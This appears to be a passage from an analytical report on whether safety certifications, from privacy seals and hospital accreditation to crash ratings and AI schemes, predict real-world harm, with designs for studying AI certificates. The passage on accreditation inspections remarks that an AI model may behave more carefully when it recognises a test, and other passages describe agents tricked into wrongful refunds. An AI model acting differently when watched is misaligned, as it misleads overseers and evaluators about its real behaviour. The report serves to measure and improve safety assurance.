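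A competing privacy seal from BBBOnLine did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) untrustworthy. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and it examined them in more detail. With so few sites, chance could explain its advantage, which disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. The stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants. A stricter scheme may therefore lose to a laxer one unless buyers can see the difference.

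### Hospital accreditation

For American hospitals, "accreditation" means an outside body's approval of the hospital itself, which is closer to what other industries call certification. Hospitals need either accreditation or a state inspection to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. About three quarters pay a private organisation for accreditation, usually The Joint Commission.

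*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. The study used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions for 15 common illnesses and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for the patients' health and the type of hospital.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
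|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the difference in readmissions for illness and the lower patient rating met the researchers' strict standard for ruling out chance. The gap in deaths from illness narrowly missed it. If that gap is real, it amounts to four lives per 1,000 admissions, which is enough to matter. But accredited hospitals were usually larger and more urban, and probably richer, so even this gap may reflect selection that the adjustments didn't remove.

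The comparison is also narrower than headlines about it suggested. The state-inspected hospitals were still inspected, so the study can show whether private accreditation adds anything to government inspection, but not what would happen to patients if nobody inspected hospitals.

Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon, objected that accreditation doesn't improve every aspect of care, and that studies should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. That is fair if the accreditor names those outcomes in advance. Otherwise, supporters could pick whichever measure improved. Patients who choose an accredited hospital also presumably expect a better chance of survival.

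The choice of hospital accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 1,043 large hospitals accredited by either The Joint Commission, which visits every three years, or DNV, which visits every year. Of 24 measures, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

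Inspections can nevertheless affect outcomes while they last. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during surprise visits by The Joint Commission with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during the visits were less likely to die within 30 days, and the death rate returned to its previous level after the inspectors left. Differences between hospitals can't explain this, because each hospital was compared with itself. Staff were probably more careful when someone was watching, and an AI model might similarly behave more carefully if it recognises a test.

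Research from other settings is more mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a literature review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none concluded that the overall effect was harmful. Several found fewer deaths at hospitals that met most of an accreditor's standards than at hospitals that met few, a difference that a simple pass does not show.

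*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time and found no significant gains, and deaths in hospital rose after accreditation. One possible reason is that accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients. Something similar could happen to the refund agent if shops give it larger refunds to handle because it is certified.

### Crash-test ratings

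The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has the most convincing record of these schemes. In its side test, introduced in 2003, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Engineers measure the forces on two dummies and how far the side of the car caves in, then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS doesn't need the carmaker to apply, so a carmaker can't avoid a rating for a weak design by opting out.

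*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, by Teoh and Lund, compared the ratings with federal records of crashes from 2000 to 2009. All the cars had side airbags for the head and chest, so the airbags alone can't explain the results. The last column shows results adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Adjusted risk compared with "poor" |
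|---|---|---|
| Good | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 347 | |

These ratings leave out the dummy in the back seat. Under IIHS's published rating for the whole car, drivers of marginal cars died slightly less often than drivers of acceptable ones, though drivers of good cars still died far less often than drivers of poor ones.

Teoh and Lund both worked for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings work, but the government collected the data on deaths. A more serious problem is that cautious drivers may be more likely to buy cars rated good. Counting deaths per crash removes much of this problem, though reckless drivers may also have worse crashes. Cars rated good also had 57% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in frontal crashes, even though the side test doesn't measure frontal protection. The researchers attribute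 this to stronger bodies, but other safety features or safer drivers could explain part of it.

*Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, by Harless and Hoffer, accounts for differences between drivers by comparing versions of the same vehicle line that received different ratings in frontal tests, since the buyers of an old and a new version of one family car are probably much alike. According to VCU (2007), the researchers' university, the ratings were useful for cars but not for trucks, where models with the worst possible score had lower driver death rates on average than those with the best. Harless and Hoffer also summarize earlier work, noting that tests generally predict deaths in crashes that resemble the laboratory's, but are poor or inconsistent predictors of deaths in other crashes.

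Since 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has tested cars by driving them at 40 mph into a barrier that overlaps only a quarter of the car's front. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were just 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of those rated poor. The study included all frontal crashes because federal data don't identify small overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger.

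A rating also stops helping buyers choose once nearly every product earns the top grade. In 2003, only 17% of the cars in IIHS side-impact tests were rated good. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts of vehicles* (Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) reports that the figure had reached 93% by the 2012 to 2014 model years, but that side impacts still caused about a quarter of car occupant deaths. The test may well have had a useful treatment effect by pushing carmakers to build stronger cars, but it no longer tells buyers much about which car to choose.

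### What the predictive schemes had, and what AI has

| Scheme | Data on harm | What the certifier checks | How stable the product is | How often products fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS side rating | Federal crash records | A crash | A design lasts for years | 83% missed the top grade in 2003 |
| OHSAS 18001 | Government statistics and registers | Procedures | Workplaces keep changing | The studies give no figure |
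| TRUSTe's seal | SiteAdvisor's tests | Mostly applicants' statements | A site can change overnight | Two revocations in ten years |
| Hospital accreditation | Medicare records | Mostly staffing and procedures | Staff and patients keep changing | The studies give no figure |

Four schemes are too few to prove which feature makes a certificate predictive. Outside data on harm clearly isn't enough, because all four schemes had it, though it did let other people discover that TRUSTe's seal was misleading. The other three features distinguish the crash ratings from the other schemes more clearly, and there is a plausible reason for each to matter. A realistic test measures the danger itself, a stable design keeps the result accurate, and a grade that many products miss helps buyers tell products apart.

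AI products most obviously lack **data on harm**. The shop knows which refunds went wrong, and AIUC sees the claims on its own policies, but neither has to publish anything. Public lists of AI incidents draw largely on news reports and don't record how often people used each product, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. AI has no equivalent of the federal crash records, which list every fatal crash on public roads and the model of car involved.

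AI products have one advantage here, because they are used enough for common failures to add up quickly. Teoh and Lund needed ten years of records to find 357 driver deaths. If 100 shops each had 100 conversations a day with the refund agent, and one in 1,000 ended in a wrong payment, the shops would record 357 wrong payments in 36 days. Rare harms, such as a teenager's suicide, would still take years to count.

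Some products can be tested realistically. A tester can ask the refund agent for money through the same chat window that a fraudster uses, which tests the danger much more directly than reading a safety policy does. AIUC-1 includes tests of this kind, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness as OHSAS 18001. But fraudsters change their methods, unlike the roadside obstacles that car crash tests simulate.

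The refund agent can change after certification, but a downloaded image model stays the same, as a car's side structure does. However, people run such models on their own computers, where nobody records the harm.

No AI certification scheme appears to publish how many applicants it rejects. Without these figures, a buyer can't tell whether an AI certificate is more like the 2003 side-impact rating, which most cars failed to earn, or TRUSTe's seal, which almost no holder lost.

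## How to find out whether an AI certificate predicts safety

Finding out whether an AI certificate predicts safety requires comparing the harm that certified and uncertified products do in use. A search of research papers and the web found no study that compares incidents, insurance claims or complaints between the two groups, although insurers may have made such comparisons privately. Publishing refusals would show only how hard a certificate is to get.

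The closest evidence concerns tests rather than certificates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how AI behaves in the real world. Several of the works it cites for this are evaluation frameworks or catalogues of risks, which give reasons to expect a gap but don't measure one. Two of the cited studies are more concrete. In one, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The other covered more than 300,000 interactions in a medical setting and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

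Neither study compared test scores with injuries or financial losses. The researchers who trained the warm models found the errors by testing, so a scheme with the right tests could have caught them. The result matters to a certification body mainly because it suggests that a small change to a product can introduce errors. If the software company gives its refund agent a friendlier tone, the agent may become more likely to agree with a customer who wrongly insists on a refund.

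New certification methods need the same kind of check. Levy and Perl demonstrated theirs on an automatic emergency braking scenario, but left a trial on a deployed system to future work.

### From a test score to harm

A test measures only the middle term of this product:

> expected harm = how often the situation occurs × how often the product fails in it × how often the failure hurts someone

Suppose the refund agent has a million conversations a year, and fraudsters start 1,000 of them. The agent pays out in 2% of those 1,000, and the shop recovers the money half the time, which leaves 10 losses a year. If the software company halves the agent's failure rate to get the certificate, losses should fall to five. But if the shop trusts the certificate, stops comparing refunds with returned parcels and so recovers nothing, it will still have 10 losses a year, even though the agent does better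 in tests.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) show how much the first term matters. For each kind of harmful request in a benchmark, they multiplied the share that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, didn't refuse by how common that kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

| Request | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Harmful requests not refused, per million queries |
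|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates for sexual and violent content are only four percentage points apart, but the model would let through almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones. This estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, and WildChat's users may differ from a given product's customers.

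The table also leaves out how bad each failure is. Eleven harmful answers about self-harm could do more damage than 11,500 about sex. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels.

The researchers calculated a dollar figure in one case, the yearly cost of copyright infringement for a hypothetical platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year. They assumed that 1% of queries are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, that the model reproduces copyrighted material in 0.6% of those attempts, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment, and that a typical award is $31,591. After rounding each figure to a power of ten or so, they estimated a cost of about $10,000 a year.

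Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration, and some of the inputs are weak. The 1% covers all such attempts, most of which probably have nothing to do with copyright. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few awards in the millions. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected cost is nearer $180,000 a year. Changing this figure affects the estimate far more than a longer test of the model would, so a scheme that wants to predict harm should spend some of its testing budget on finding out what happens after a failure.

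### The data a study needs

To compare certified and uncertified products, researchers need four kinds of data:

- **A register of applications.** It should list refusals and withdrawn applications as well as certificates, with dates, test scores, assurance levels and add-ons. If failed products are missing, researchers can't tell whether the test separated good products from bad ones.
- **A fixed definition of an incident.** For the refund agent, it could be a payment of at least $20 to someone with no right to it, discovered within 90 days.
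- **Usage figures.** An agent with ten wrong payments in a million conversations is safer than one with five in 10,000.
- **Reports that don't depend on certification.** The same people should look for incidents in the same way in both groups.

The first step is to define "AI incident", because people disagree about what counts as one. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) describes three recorded cases that may not be AI incidents under some definitions, and notes that reviewers classify harms differently.

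A comparison of total harm can depend mostly on how much each product is used. Yu and colleagues estimated how much harm chatbots might do to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. Two models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5, gave inadequate answers equally often, in 12.5% of cases. The estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A regulator deciding whom to inspect first could reasonably use the total. A study of certificates should use harm per conversation, because total harm would mostly measure how widely each product is used.

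### Why current incident databases fall short

Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper treats the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but people also used AI much more over this period, so the counts can't show it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked example on how often chatbots respond badly to American users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, the researchers estimated that conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But all conversations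 on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, and the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling or flat while use grew. Still, someone who looked only at the database would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

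News-based data on self-driving cars can be checked directly because California requires companies that test the cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.12. The news-based records were also 170 days late on average, and a refund agent that changes every week could go through 24 versions in that time.

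According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. These may also be the companies most likely to buy certificates, which would make certified products look less safe than they are.

Some harms hardly appear in incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that slow harms such as dependence rarely produce an event that anyone reports. The researchers also didn't record which company supplied or deployed the AI, so nobody could use their coding to compare certified companies with others. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many serious failures look so ordinary that organisations come to accept them. If the refund agent politely gives a plausible but wrong reason for refusing $30, the customer may never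 discover the error and so never report it.

New reporting laws won't fill these gaps soon. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found that under the EU's rules, reports go to authorities that have no duty to publish them. California's law and the one New York will introduce in 2027 cover only extreme events, such as catastrophes and security breaches, at a few frontier developers.

### How honest reporting can make certified products look worse

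A certified company often has staff who look for incidents and a procedure for recording them, so it may report a larger share of its incidents than an uncertified company does. Suppose 1,000 uncertified agents cause 40 incidents in a year and 1,000 certified agents cause 30. If the uncertified companies report half of theirs and the certified companies report 90%, a database will contain 20 incidents for the uncertified agents and 27 for the certified ones. The certified agents will have 35% more incidents in the database even though they caused 25% fewer.

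The bias can also go the other way, because a company that could lose its certificate has a reason not to report incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that incident data typically reflect reporting practices more than what happened. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) proposes certifying organisations for how well they report incidents. This could improve the records overall, but it would make comparing certified and uncertified companies nearly meaningless.

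For the refund agent, the shops are a better source of data than the software company because they can match refunds with returned parcels whether or not the agent is certified. Researchers could also hire testers to pose as customers with both certified and uncertified agents, which would catch wrongful refusals.

### Four ways to compare products

Comparing incidents per conversation between certified and uncertified agents can show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Researchers need a more careful study design to tell how much of any difference comes from certification making agents safer and how much from safer agents being more likely to get certified.

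The American workplace study used a **matched before-and-after comparison**. For AI agents, researchers should match certified and uncertified agents on customers, underlying model and past incidents. The main threat to the comparison is another change that coincides with certification, such as a move to a better model. A company might also apply for certification after an unusually bad month, when its incidents would probably have fallen anyway. At least a year of earlier records helps researchers recognise such cases.

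Researchers can compare later incidents among products that narrowly passed and products that narrowly failed. If a scheme allows one wrong payment in 10,000 test conversations, an agent that makes one passes and an agent that makes two fails, although luck could explain the difference. If the agents that narrowly passed later cause fewer incidents, the certificate is probably responsible, perhaps because it comes with regular retests. The comparison can't measure the effect of improvements that companies made before the test, since both groups made them. The main threat to the comparison is that a company that narrowly failed can fix its agent and pass a month later. Researchers should therefore group agents by their first result and keep following those that failed.

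If 200 companies apply for certification and the auditors can handle only 100 in the first year, a lottery can decide who goes first, and the others serve as the comparison group while they wait. As in the Gujarat experiment, chance makes the two groups similar at the start. The main threat is that companies begin to improve their agents as soon as they apply, which would make certification look less effective than it is. A regulator could instead phase in a requirement by product type, but it would probably start with the most dangerous types, so the groups would differ from the start.

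Insurance claims are more reliable than news reports because insurers check losses before paying for them. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist said in Fortune (2025) that the company would track where things go wrong. But AIUC sells insurance for certified agents, so someone else would have to supply figures for uncertified ones.

The main problem with using claims data to measure safety is that claims depend on what a policy covers. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a standard form introduced in January 2026 lets American insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If an insurer waives the exclusion only for certified products, those products will have more claims than uncertified ones even if they do no more harm.

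AIUC and several insurers took part in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report that recommends a shared incident database for the industry. The database would help if it included uncertified products and recorded each policy's terms. The report also proposes an anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's system for aviation. People would probably report more faults anonymously, but researchers could use the reports to compare certified and uncertified products only if each one included the product's certification status.

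### How many products a study needs

Each design also needs enough incidents to rule out chance. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

> n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of product-years (one product in use for one year), and a and b are the incidents per product-year without and with certification. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

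| Incidents per 100 product-years without certification | Product-years per group to detect a 20% reduction | Product-years per group to detect a 50% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88 | 12 |
| 4 | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| 0.04 | 880,000 | 120,000 |

In every row, the study needs about 640 incidents in total to detect a 20% reduction and about 70 to detect a 50% reduction. The lottery with 100 agents in each group would therefore be too small in the middle row, where the formula requires 196 product-years per group even if certification prevented every incident.

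The formula assumes that all the agents in a group have the same underlying rate, which is unlikely. If their rates typically differ from the average by a fraction k, each group also needs at least this many separate products, no matter how many conversations each one has:

> n = 7.85 × k² × (a² + b²) / (a − b)²

With k at one half, a study needs about 80 agents per group to detect a 20% reduction and about 10 to detect a 50% reduction. Adding conversations with the same five agents can't make up for having too few agents.

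Incidents can also cluster. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model update could cause dozens of agents to make wrong payments in the same week. Researchers should count such a cluster as closer to one event than to dozens, and compare certified and uncertified agents that use the same model.

The same report estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If a study waited three years to collect more incidents, it would mostly describe products that are no longer sold.

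### What near misses can replace

For rarer harms, researchers can count near misses, which are failures stopped before they hurt anyone. For example, the refund agent might try to pay a fraudster $180 after the shop has reached its daily limit. If near misses are 100 times as common as the incidents in the middle row, the top row applies. A study that also allows for differences between agents could then detect a 20% reduction within a year with about 170 agents in each group.

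Near misses can stand in for harm only if products with more near misses also go on to do more harm. Researchers can check this for a common harm, where they can count both. Certification must also not change how companies record near misses. If a scheme requires a filter that logs every blocked payment, certified agents will have long logs while agents without a filter have none. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the payment provider's records, which are kept the same way for both groups.

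For suicide among users of companion chatbots, the near misses could be warning signs that a chatbot overlooked. Clinicians could look for these in a random sample of real conversations, under strict privacy rules. The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that they would find many. But nobody knows how many overlooked warnings lead to a death, so finding fewer of them would not be enough to support a claim that there were fewer suicides.

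Near misses probably can't show whether a certificate predicts safety from the rarest catastrophes. A company that narrowly prevents its model from helping with a biological attack may have good reasons to keep the details secret, and there may be only a few such cases worldwide.

### Whether assurance levels and add-ons earn their labels

Assurance levels grade audits rather than products, so Level 3 agents won't necessarily have fewer incidents than Level 1 agents. However, auditors of Level 3 agents should have missed fewer serious faults.

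A scheme owner can plant faults to measure how many each level of audit misses. Companies supply agents that contain hidden faults, and separate teams of auditors examine them at each level without knowing what to look for. If a light audit misses half of serious faults and a deeper one misses a quarter, as assumed in the earlier cost example, about 55 planted faults would give the scheme owner an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five faults in each of 11 agents, the audits would cost about $2 million at the prices in that example. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the scheme owner should also give a deeper audit to some products that passed a light one.

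A little evidence suggests that deeper checks find more problems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a full self-certification of an open-source system that recognises emotions in faces. Technical tests revealed reliability problems that a document review could have missed. However, the study covered only one system, and the researchers assessed it themselves.

An add-on should predict the harm it covers better than other harms. Suppose agents with the payments add-on make 30% fewer wrong payments than other agents. If they leak only 5% fewer addresses, the add-on appears to measure something about payments. If they leak 28% fewer, it may only show that careful companies buy add-ons, in which case buyers would learn nearly as much from a single, cheaper certificate.

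Evaluating an add-on for emotional dependence would require different data because people rarely report this harm. Researchers could ask teenagers who use certified chatbots and those who use uncertified ones the same questions every few months, for instance about sleep and time with friends.

### When to revise or close a scheme

As with a pass rule, the scheme owner should set its thresholds before the data arrive. These would be reasonable starting points:

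| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A deeper audit finds less than 10 percentage points more of the planted faults than a light one | Merge the two levels |
| A study large enough to detect a 50% reduction in an add-on's harm finds no difference | Suspend the add-on and rewrite its tests |
| Six or more of 50 randomly chosen certified products exceed the scheme's failure limit in use | Stop issuing certificates until the tests are stricter |
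| Certified products do more harm per use than uncertified ones, by more than chance can explain | Take the badge off public display |
| A study large enough to detect a 20% reduction finds that certification has no effect | Stop requiring the certificate by law or listing rule |
| Both of the last two findings hold | Close the scheme |
| No usable data after three years | State on the badge that nobody has measured its effect on safety |

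The 10-point threshold allows for chance variation. If the true detection rate is 25 percentage points higher for a deeper audit, a test with 55 faults at each level would show a difference of less than 10 points only about 5% of the time. The limit of six products assumes that the scheme owner tolerates false passes among 5% of its certified products. At that rate, a sample of 50 would contain six or more false passes less than 4% of the time.

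If certified products do more harm than uncertified ones only because riskier companies apply for certification, the audits may still be worth continuing, but a public badge would mislead buyers.

A scheme owner loses its income if it closes its scheme, so the accreditation body, or a panel with no stake in the fees, should decide when a threshold has been crossed.
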